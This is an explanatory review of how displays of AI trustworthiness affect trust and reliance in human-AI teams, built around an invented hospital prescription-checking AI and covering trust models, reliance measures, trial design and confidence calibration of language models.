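# Displays of AI trustworthiness in human-AI teams and their effect on team trust

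## What trust, trustworthiness and their display mean in a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The people have to decide how much to rely on the AI's output, but they can seldom inspect the AI's inner workings and see only its interface. A trustworthiness display is any element of that interface that conveys how much the AI deserves trust, such as a percentage, a certificate or an apology. Research on these displays draws on organisational psychology, which supplied the standard model of trust between colleagues, and on engineering studies of how pilots and plant operators use automation.

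Suppose a hospital ward has an AI for checking prescriptions. A doctor writes the prescription, the AI compares it with the patient's records and marks it "error" or "no error", and a nurse gives the drug. Next to each verdict, a panel shows both clinicians how far to trust it. Either clinician can overrule the AI. This example is invented, but Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*. In their case, nurses work with an AI that recommends treatment, and they may reject a correct medication suggestion or accept a wrong one.

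### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness is how far the AI deserves trust. It is a property of the AI, and on the ward it includes the share of prescription errors the AI catches and the share of sound prescriptions it wrongly flags. Trust is a person's attitude. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Reliance is acting on the AI's output, such as giving the drug because the verdict was "no error", and unlike trust it can be observed directly.

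*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, describes a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See define trust as the attitude, and they class the "willingness" in Mayer and colleagues' definition as an intention. Both definitions separate trust from behaviour, so the disagreement matters little to a designer. It matters more that any step in the sequence can fail to lead to the next.

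Trust does not match trustworthiness when a person has poor information. The ward's AI may catch nearly every dosing error, but if the doctor's first experience of it was a run of false alarms, she may have little trust in it for months. Lee and See report that low reliability at the start leaves trust lower even after reliability has improved.

People may also rely on an AI they do not trust, or fail to rely on one they do, for more ordinary reasons. At the end of a double shift, with eleven patients waiting and no time to recalculate doses, the nurse follows the AI's verdict even though he distrusts it. Lee and See describe the reverse case, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Among people, Mayer and colleagues note that someone may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.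 A hospital rule that required a written reason for every overruled verdict could likewise produce a lot of reliance without any trust.

People's confidence in themselves can also keep their reliance on an AI from matching its trustworthiness. A doctor may trust an AI with an excellent record but trust her own judgement more. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance derived from their own behaviour and exactly equalled it. How often the doctor overrules the AI would therefore be weak evidence of how much she trusts it, and measures of reliance cannot replace measures of trust.

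### Ability, integrity and benevolence

The model of Mayer and colleagues divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so people may trust a colleague with technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Integrity means that the trusted party adheres to principles the trusting party finds acceptable. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do the other good, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor may help a protégé without duty or reward. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Trust also depends on the trusting party's general propensity to trust, which operates before they have any evidence about the other party.

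Mayer and colleagues wrote about perceived trustworthiness, or what one employee believes about another's ability, integrity and benevolence. The same three categories can describe actual trustworthiness, as long as one keeps checking whether the perception matches it.

Ability is the part of trustworthiness that applies most easily to an AI. Lee and See call it performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. On the ward, its performance is how many errors it catches and misses for each drug and patient group.

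Integrity is harder to translate to automation. Lee and See interpret it as process, meaning how the automation operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. For the ward's AI, it could mean applying the same published dosing limits to every prescription, whoever wrote it and whichever company makes the drug. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) revises the 2004 account for systems that work with people more as colleagues, and treats integrity largely as consistency. Consistency is not enough, because a party can be consistently self-serving, as Mayer and colleagues had already pointed out. An AI that always approved the products of its maker's commercial partner would be consistent too. Evidence of consistent behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the clinicians would accept the principles behind it.

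Researchers disagree about whether benevolence applies to AI. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties whom the truster perceives as acting "with volition". Lee and See hold that automation lacks intentionality, so they replace benevolence with purpose, which covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. They add that automation embodies its designers' intentions and that people may attribute motives to it anyway, especially when it speaks. Lucas and colleagues agree that benevolence does not strictly apply to the machine, but they still consider the benevolence of its designers and of the employers who adopt it. Ulfert and colleagues apply all three parts of trustworthiness directly to AI team members and define benevolence within a team as concern for the team's good.

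This matters when somebody proposes to put "I am here to keep your patients safe" on the panel. On the view of Lucas and colleagues, the sentence is a claim about a company and a hospital, and one can check it by asking what the developers built the system to do and what the hospital does with its records of overruled verdicts. If it is a claim about the AI's own concern for patients, it is hard to say how anyone could check it. The first, indirect reading is more useful to a designer, but Lucas and colleagues also argue that users tend to assume a decent purpose even where the developers had selfish or malicious ones. The clinicians may therefore credit the AI with goodwill before the panel has shown them anything.

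Trust in automation can also develop in the opposite order from trust between people. Between people, Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter early and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops. But in experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high trust in that purpose, before they had seen much of its performance. Lucas and colleagues add that people commonly assume a new machine is perfect until it makes its first error. So people who see an AI's display of trustworthiness on its first day probably already expect too much of the AI.

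### Calibrated trust, over-trust and under-trust

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the AI's actual trustworthiness. Over-trust is more trust than the AI's trustworthiness warrants, and under-trust is less. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, over-trust above it, and under-trust, which they call distrust, below. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty greatly over-trusted their automated navigation system. When it malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills under-trusted automated controllers, so they rejected them and gave up part of the benefit.

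"Distrust" has since acquired a narrower sense. Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, use it only for the belief that the other party may not act in one's interest. A nurse on his first day who has not yet formed an opinion of the AI does not distrust it in this sense, but he may still under-trust it.

A person's trust can match an AI's overall reliability and still be wrong for each task. Suppose that the ward's AI catches 98 of every 100 errors in adults' prescriptions and 70 of every 100 in children's, and that the two kinds of error are equally common. Its overall rate is then 84 in 100. A nurse who expects that rate for every prescription will trust the AI too much with children's prescriptions and too little with adults'. The nurse's trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which trust attaches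 to particular functions of a system instead of to the system as a whole. They use temporal specificity for the degree to which trust follows changes from moment to moment, such as a drop in the AI's performance while laboratory results are missing. They also describe trust as having poor resolution when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust.

Experience alone is an unreliable way to learn how far to trust an AI. People mostly learn how good automation is by relying on it, so a system that nobody trusts goes unused and has little chance to show that it works. People monitor a highly trusted system less, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See describe both effects. The main purpose of a trustworthiness display is therefore to give clinicians evidence that they would not get from their own use of the AI.

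### From a tool to a team

Tielman and colleagues require a human-AI team to have at least one person and one AI agent, with a shared goal, distinct roles and some interdependence. Ulfert and colleagues add that the AI must have some autonomy in how it decides, adapts and communicates. A doctor who works out a dose on a calculator is using a tool, not working in a team. The ward is a modest example of a human-AI team because the AI has its own job and does it without being asked, and the nurse's work depends on both the AI's assessment and the doctor's prescription.

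By this definition, a single doctor with the AI could already be a team. Adding the nurse introduces a kind of trust that the pair did not need. If the doctor has accepted a "no error" verdict, the nurse has to consider both how good the AI is and how well the doctor judges it. Lee and See called the latter meta trust, the trust that another person's trust in the automation is appropriate. They noted in 2004 that research had not yet looked at groups of people who share responsibility for automation.

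Team trust is the members' shared trust in the team as a whole, including both people and AI systems. It differs from an individual member's trust in the AI, such as a doctor's or a nurse's. In the multilevel framework of Ulfert and colleagues, however, these individual relationships help shape team trust.

### The kinds of display, and what they are for

For trust to develop between a person and an AI team member, Ulfert and colleagues argue, each has to display its trustworthiness in a way that the other can understand. The ward's panel could do so by several means:

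- figures, such as "91% sure" beside a verdict;
- explanations and plans, such as a line stating that the dose exceeds the limit for this patient's kidney function, or a list of the checks still to come;
- social signals, such as a warm voice or an apology after a missed error;
- labels, such as the mark of an outside body that has certified the system;
- warnings, such as a notice that nobody has tested the AI on newborns.

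All of these can affect trust, but they differ in whether they are connected to how well the AI performs. The older research that Lee and See collected contains examples of both kinds. In a 1996 signal-detection task, Montgomery and Sorkin used brightness to show how reliable each information source was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Fogg and colleagues found in 2001 that a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, though such a photograph would presumably have done the same for a bad article. Ockerman (1999) observed that pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. None of these experiments involved a present-day AI system, but this difference between displays does not depend on the technology.

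Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." More than twenty years later, Tielman and colleagues observe that much of the work on trust in AI has still aimed to increase it, and that few researchers have studied how to lower trust that is too high. A study's aim affects what its results can tell a designer. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports mixed findings on transparency. In one study, a graphical and textual account of an AI's decision process raised users' trust, while in simulated military target detection, different degrees of transparency made no significant difference to trust. Both findings concern the level of trust, but neither shows whether participants ended up trusting the system as much as it deserved. An increase would have been harmful for people who already trusted it too much.

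Measuring behaviour can separate the two aims, which a trust score cannot do. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (2022) describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Participants relied on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability, while trust that came from its transparency increased correct rejections, which are what a patient needs from a doctor or nurse when the AI's verdict is wrong. A single experiment with simulated drones cannot settle how a prescription panel should look, but it suggests testing whether the panel would lower clinicians' trust if an update made the ward's AI worse overnight.

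## Deciding what a display should achieve and testing whether it does

The designer of the ward's panel has to decide what would count as success before starting the design. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is not enough, because trust can rise while people get worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

In an example with invented figures, an AI answers 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a prescription contains an error, and gets 80 right. People see its answers alone, with display A or with display B, and rate their trust in the AI on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who rejects an answer gives the opposite one.

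| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 25 points | 5 points | 70 points |
| Final answers right, of 100 | 70 | 78 | 88 |

Display A raises trust the most and raises accuracy from 70 to 78, but it also shrinks the gap between the two acceptance rates from 25 points to 5, so people accept nearly everything, right or wrong. A designer who measured only trust and accuracy would miss this problem. If people had simply accepted every answer, they would have got 80 right. The team therefore does worse than the AI alone with display A, while with display B it gets eight more answers right than the AI alone.

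Accuracy rises with display A only because the AI is usually right. If a display raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, people gain eight right answers and lose two, without learning anything about when the AI errs. With a much less accurate AI, the same change would lower accuracy. If the AI were right on only half the questions and the acceptance rates stayed as they are in the table, people would get about 62 right without a display, 52 with display A and 85 with display B. Display A lowers accuracy whenever the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time.

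A better aim for the panel is to help clinicians accept more of the AI's correct verdicts and fewer of its wrong ones, and to help the clinicians and the AI do better together than either would alone.

### Trust questionnaires and agreement rates

A trust questionnaire is still useful because it measures the attitude itself, but it is hard to tell whether a rating is too high. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) point out in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that trust and a system's capability lie on different scales, so one cannot compare them directly. For example, we don't know which trust rating out of 5 suits an AI that is right 80% of the time.

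Ratings also predict behaviour rather weakly. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice, which was right in 11 cases. Participants' trust ratings correlated with how often they agreed with the AI at only r = .25, accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation between a questionnaire score and following the AI's advice, r = .425, but this still accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

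The agreement rate is the share of questions on which a person's final answer matches the AI's. It measures behaviour, but it counts agreement with right and wrong answers equally. In the example, the rate is 70% without a display, 94% with A and 76% with B, which again puts A first. It also includes coincidental agreement. Spillner and colleagues observe that someone whose own hunches usually match the AI's will often agree with it without necessarily trusting it.

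The switch rate removes the coincidences by measuring how often people adopted the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) used both rates and added accuracy on the questions with initial disagreement, because neither rate reflects whether the AI was right.

Separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

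### Measures that use the person's first answer

Even the gap between the two acceptance rates can mislead, because it depends partly on what people would have answered anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of measures that need an answer from the person before the AI's advice appears:

- Relative AI reliance: of the questions on which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share on which the person switched to the right answer.
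- Relative self-reliance: of the questions on which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share on which the person kept the right answer.

Perfect reliance would score 100% on both measures. They exclude questions where the first answer already matched the AI's, because one cannot infer reliance from those questions, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains.

Suppose the people in the example first answer all 100 questions unaided. They correctly answer 40 of the 80 questions the AI gets right and 18 of the 20 it gets wrong, for a total of 58. Suppose also that they never change an answer the AI agrees with. That leaves 58 disagreements. The AI is right in 40 and the person is right in 18.

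Without a display, people switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 40 disagreements where it is right (50%) and in 8 of the 18 where it is wrong (44%), so they can hardly tell the cases apart. Most of the 25-point gap in the first table came from their first answers, which matched half of the AI's right answers but only a tenth of its wrong ones.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
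| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 40 (50%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 18 (56%) | 2 of 18 (11%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Right answers lost through too much or too little reliance | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Right answers lost through failing to tell cases apart | 16 | 8 | 4 |

A designer who reported only relative AI reliance would again choose display A. The two measures can move in opposite directions in real experiments too. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

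### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

The last two rows of the table use a method from decision theory. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction that display A also produces. People with display A do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should rely on the AI more. Yet 18 of their 22 errors come from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which suggests they should rely on it less.

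Guo and colleagues resolve this by defining the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Then, in four steps, they compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees both answers and chooses between them.

1. Find the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. In the example, the AI's 80 right answers beat the person's 58.
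2. Find the benchmark, which is the best expected result from choosing case by case. With perfect knowledge of who is right it would be 98, because on two questions both are wrong. The most that combining the two can add is therefore 18.
3. Find the best result for a decision-maker who has to adopt the AI's answer as often as people actually did. The shortfall from the benchmark is the reliance loss.
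4. Subtract people's actual result from the result in step 3. What remains is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI on the wrong questions.

The ideal decision-maker would switch in 40 of the 58 disagreements. People switch in 28 without a display, 12 too few, and in 52 with display A, 12 too many. Display A leaves the reliance loss the same but turns under-reliance into over-reliance. With display B, people switch in 34 and get 8 of the 18 extra right answers the combination could provide.

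With display A, the discrimination loss falls from 16 to 8, but people have not become better judges. Of their 52 switches, 36 are to a right answer, the same number that switching on 52 randomly chosen disagreements would have produced on average. The loss falls because people who accept nearly everything have few choices left to get wrong. A trial should therefore report both of Schemmer's measures alongside the discrimination loss.

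The benchmark of 98 is also set high, because nobody on the ward could know in every case who was right. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by treating an experiment's own data as the whole truth, and a lower one by grouping similar cases. They divide each loss by the possible gain over the baseline, and they allow some errors to count more than others. The ward would need this weighting, because a missed tenfold overdose does far more harm than an unnecessary call to the pharmacy.

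The distinction affects what a designer should change. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and suspected that explanations had failed to help because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on the AI too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a display that only made people more cautious would have recovered little of it. In an older experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers, so no display could have made the team much better than its AI. Both experiments used older AI systems, but this way of dividing up the losses does not depend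 on the type of AI.

### How researchers have measured calibration

Few experiments on displays have used such detailed measures. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers and found 96, the earliest from 1992, that tried to match people's trust to what an automated system could do. They excluded studies that compared trust with and without an explanation but ignored how capable the system was. Much of this work concerns older automation. Many papers did not describe the technology behind their system, and only eight specifically mentioned artificial intelligence.

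The most common method was to compare trust in a reliable system with trust in an unreliable one, and to call trust calibrated if people trusted the reliable one more. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against this. People who rate a 90% reliable system at 4.5 and a 60% reliable one at 4.2 rank the systems correctly, but they may still over-trust the worse one. Other researchers correlated trust with reliability as reliability changed. This is closer to the definition of calibrated trust, but people whose trust changes a great deal may be overreacting.

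In 18 papers, researchers compared participants' behaviour with an ideal. In 2020, for example, Jensen and colleagues had participants search images for dangerous vehicles and let them delegate some images to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate and treat anything above it as over-trust. But participants may have delegated extra images just to save work.

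Wischnewski and colleagues found that none of the 96 studies were field studies and only two were in medicine. They had excluded several other health papers because those papers aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. Many studies used trust scales with separate parts for performance, process and purpose, but few reported the parts separately. If only the combined score is reported, a panel that strengthens clinicians' belief in the AI's good purpose without changing their view of its accuracy could look like a general success.

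More recent work has moved towards measuring reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. The definitions differ enough to make results hard to compare. For example, when a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, the case counts as over-reliance under the traditional definition but is excluded from Schemmer's measures. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The review also found little research on how reliance changes over repeated use.

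### When nobody can say what the right answer was

All of these measures of appropriate reliance require someone to know whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many decisions nobody can know this. They imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The measures above would count this as appropriate reliance, because the hiker accepted a correct answer.

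Researchers typically vary an AI's trustworthiness, count how often people follow its advice and treat the result as a test of appropriate trust. Benk and Sokol accept this for what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the options and their possible consequences are known. They argue that it fails for large-world problems, in which people may not know the options or even settle on their own goals beforehand. In these problems, there may be no authority on the correct answer, and the AI may change what the user wants and therefore the standard for judging its advice. Limiting people to accepting or rejecting a recommendation also leaves out other strategies, such as waiting until the situation is clearer. They add that the objection also applies to Guo's framework, because it assumes that the decision and the way to score it are already settled.

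On the ward, the objection applies only to some decisions. A pharmacist can check whether a dose exceeds the limit for a patient's kidney function. But it would make little sense to score people for accepting the AI's "right" answer about whether a dying patient should take a sedative that would ease her pain but leave her unable to talk to her daughter. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines which AI advisors people choose for personal and moral advice of this kind, when the advisors' decisions and reasoning match the person's own in different ways. Researchers can observe such choices without an answer key, but they cannot score them as appropriate or inappropriate reliance in Schemmer's sense.

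The hiker's case is a weaker objection to calibrated trust. The AI deserved trust about distances but had not shown that it could judge safety in a storm. A hiker who took its answer as advice on the safest route over-trusted it for that function, a mistake that Lee and See's functional specificity already covers. The measurement failed because it scored only the question the AI had answered, not the one the hiker needed to answer. A trial can look for this over-trust by asking participants what a verdict covers, for instance whether "no error" means that the AI has checked for allergies.

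That would not help in the sedative case, where the disagreement may be about what matters to the patient. Benk and Sokol would judge such decisions by whether the process reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy. They concede that this is difficult, because most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

The designer of the ward's panel should sort the cases before the trial. Several pharmacists who have not seen the AI's verdicts could judge each prescription independently. The designer can then use the reliance measures for the cases where the pharmacists agree, and should analyse the rest separately and keep them out of the score. The pharmacists' independence matters because clinicians who have worked with the AI for a year may have adopted its dosing limits as their own. Even for the agreed cases, these measures cover only reliance, so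 the designer still needs to ask the trial's participants about trust.

### A sound trial of the ward's panel

The control group should see the AI's verdicts without the panel, so that any difference comes from the panel and not from having an AI. The designer also needs to know how the AI and the clinicians each perform alone. Otherwise the designer would not notice that a team using a display like A, though better than the control group, still performs worse than the AI alone.

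Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they behave. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had to answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong answers than participants who saw the advice immediately. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the same requirement reduced over-reliance. A designer could therefore collect first answers from one group to obtain the relative measures, and let another group follow the ward's usual routine to test whether the benefit holds there.

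The AI's reliability should rise and fall during the trial, with no announcement beyond what the panel displays. In a 2016 experiment, de Visser and colleagues lowered a system's reliability from 100% to 67%, then to 50% and then to 0. Such changes show whether trust follows performance, and they would expose a display like A once the AI became poor enough. Increases matter too. Wischnewski and colleagues report that improvements raised people's opinion of a system less than they should have, while people judged a system that fell from perfect reliability to 80% less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. Reliability should also differ between types of case, as it does between adults' and children's prescriptions on the ward.

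Participants could work through past prescriptions whose errors are known, since nobody should test this with wrong verdicts about real patients. They could work under normal time pressure and be paid for accuracy, losing more money for a missed error than for a false alarm. The stakes would be lower than a patient's life but higher than the imagined ones in Spillner's study. Participants should be doctors and nurses, because experts and lay people react to such systems differently. The AI must also give enough wrong verdicts to analyse. If it erred once in 50 cases, each participant would see only two errors in a session of 100, too few to estimate how often that person catches them.

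Measurement should continue over several sessions, with short trust ratings during the work and a full questionnaire at the end. One study in the review by Wischnewski and colleagues found that ratings taken during the task reflected trust better than a single rating afterwards. Repeated ratings would show whether the panel still affects trust once the team is used to it, and whether trust recovers after a period of poor performance. A system could also use these ratings to estimate the gap between trust and trustworthiness while the team works.

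Finally, the doctor and the nurse should work as a team in at least part of the trial. Each should privately rate the AI, the other clinician and the team as a whole, and the designer should record how many wrong verdicts neither of them catches. A panel might make the doctor more careful but the nurse less careful, because he assumes the doctor has already checked. The designer should also report how closely their two ratings of the team agree, because team trust is by definition shared and an average would hide a disagreement such as a 5 from the doctor and a 2 from the nurse.

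## Establishing what the display may truthfully claim

A trial shows how clinicians respond to the panel, but the panel can calibrate their trust only if its claims match the AI's performance. If it shows "90% sure" beside verdicts that are right 70% of the time, a nurse who believes it will trust the AI too much. The designer should therefore check each claim against the AI's record before anyone sees it.

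### Accuracy, overall and by type of case

Overall accuracy is easy to measure but can be misleading. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions on the ward contain an error. The AI catches 42 of them (84%, as in the earlier example) and wrongly flags 38 sound prescriptions. It judges 954 prescriptions correctly, or 95%, but an AI that marked everything "no error" would judge 950 correctly. The nurse needs to know how often the verdict in front of him is right. "No error" is right in 912 of 920 cases (99%), but "error" is right in only 42 of 80 (53%). The panel could show the matching figure next to each verdict.

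An accuracy figure from one set of cases may not hold for another. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with airport security officers that used a face-matching algorithm. The algorithm was 95% accurate on its original test data. On the experiment's own photographs, its accuracy stayed above 95% for easy pairs but was only around 60% for difficult ones, many of which showed siblings. Half the pairs the officers saw were difficult, and a display claiming 95% accuracy would have greatly overstated the algorithm's accuracy on them.

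The ward's designer should therefore test the AI on the ward's own prescriptions, with separate figures for adults and children, and repeat the test after every update. Figures from small groups are rough. If the AI gets 35 of 50 test cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%.

### Calibrated confidence

An accuracy figure describes a group of answers, while a confidence score describes one. Scores are calibrated if answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time, answers marked 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. The usual measure of how far they fall short is expected calibration error (ECE), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, define as follows:

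ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

To calculate it, one sorts all N answers into groups with similar scores. For each group m, nₘ is the number of answers, accuracyₘ is the share that are right, and confidenceₘ is the average score.

Suppose an AI marks 50 answers as 90% confident and another 50 as 60% confident. Of the answers marked 90%, 35 are right, which is 70%, so the gap is 0.20. Of those marked 60%, 30 are right, so there is no gap. Each group is half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This average understates the problem for the ward, because all of the error is in the answers marked 90%, which a busy nurse is least likely to check.

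A low calibration error does not make the scores useful either. The AI in the example is right 65 times out of 100, so a panel that marked every answer 65% would have a calibration error of zero but would not show which ones to check. Two other measures help reveal this problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

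| | Original scores | Every answer marked 65% | "90%" relabelled as "70%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Relabelling removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC at 0.55, because it does not change how the scores rank the answers. A designer with enough test data can therefore fix poor calibration this way, but not scores that barely separate right answers from wrong ones. It would be better to leave such scores off the panel and show accuracy by type of case.

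Calibration error is also a poor way to choose between two AIs. If both report 100% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30, although neither gives any warning of its mistakes. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare models on questions that both got right or both got wrong, among other methods. These comparisons often reversed the calibration ranking.

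### Confidence scores from language models

If the ward's AI uses a language model, the designer can obtain a confidence score in three main ways:

- Token probabilities: the model generates text in small units called tokens and computes a probability for each. The score is usually their geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 0.71.
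- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the model for a number along with its answer.
- Agreement: the system asks the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that match the one on display. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten repeats.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five small open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, but calibration error stayed at about 0.31 because scores that had been too low were now too high. Stated confidence had a larger calibration error of 0.43. A designer should therefore test the scores with the exact prompt the ward will use. Many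 commercial models do not provide token probabilities.

Any model can give a confidence estimate, but the quality of these estimates varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so these scores are a poor guide to how the models would do with prescriptions.

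Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were above 90%, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the test's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident in its "buried" condition. On proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.12 on average but only 0.008 at its highest confidence level. Gemini 3.1 had an error of 0.12 both on average and at its highest confidence level. The error at that level matters more than the average for a nurse deciding which verdicts to accept unchecked.

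Agreement can mislead because a model can make the same mistake ten times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on 50 difficult science questions, using an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated somewhat more strongly with correctness (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, either difference could be chance. In the forecasting tests of *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), taking the share of "yes" answers over ten repeats gave less accurate forecasts than asking for a probability directly, and it improved calibration only in some cases.

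### Reliability over long tasks

Clinicians can learn little about a task with many steps from a confidence score for one verdict. Suppose the ward's AI also searched records, queried the pharmacy's database and drafted each patient's medication list for discharge. An early mistake could affect every later step.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The measures cover consistency between repeated runs, robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its success), and safety (how often agents break rules and how much harm results).

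Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, which accuracy does not show. Of two agents that are both 80% accurate, one might always succeed at 80 of 100 tasks and always fail at the other 20, while the other has an 80% chance of success at every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. The panel could list the kinds of task that need checking for the first agent, but staff would have to check everything the second agent does because it could fail at any task.

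Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but consistency remained low. The models' confidence had become a better indicator of whether they had succeeded in customer-service tasks, but not in general assistant tasks. The researchers exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures. A single reliability percentage on the ward's panel could hide them too.

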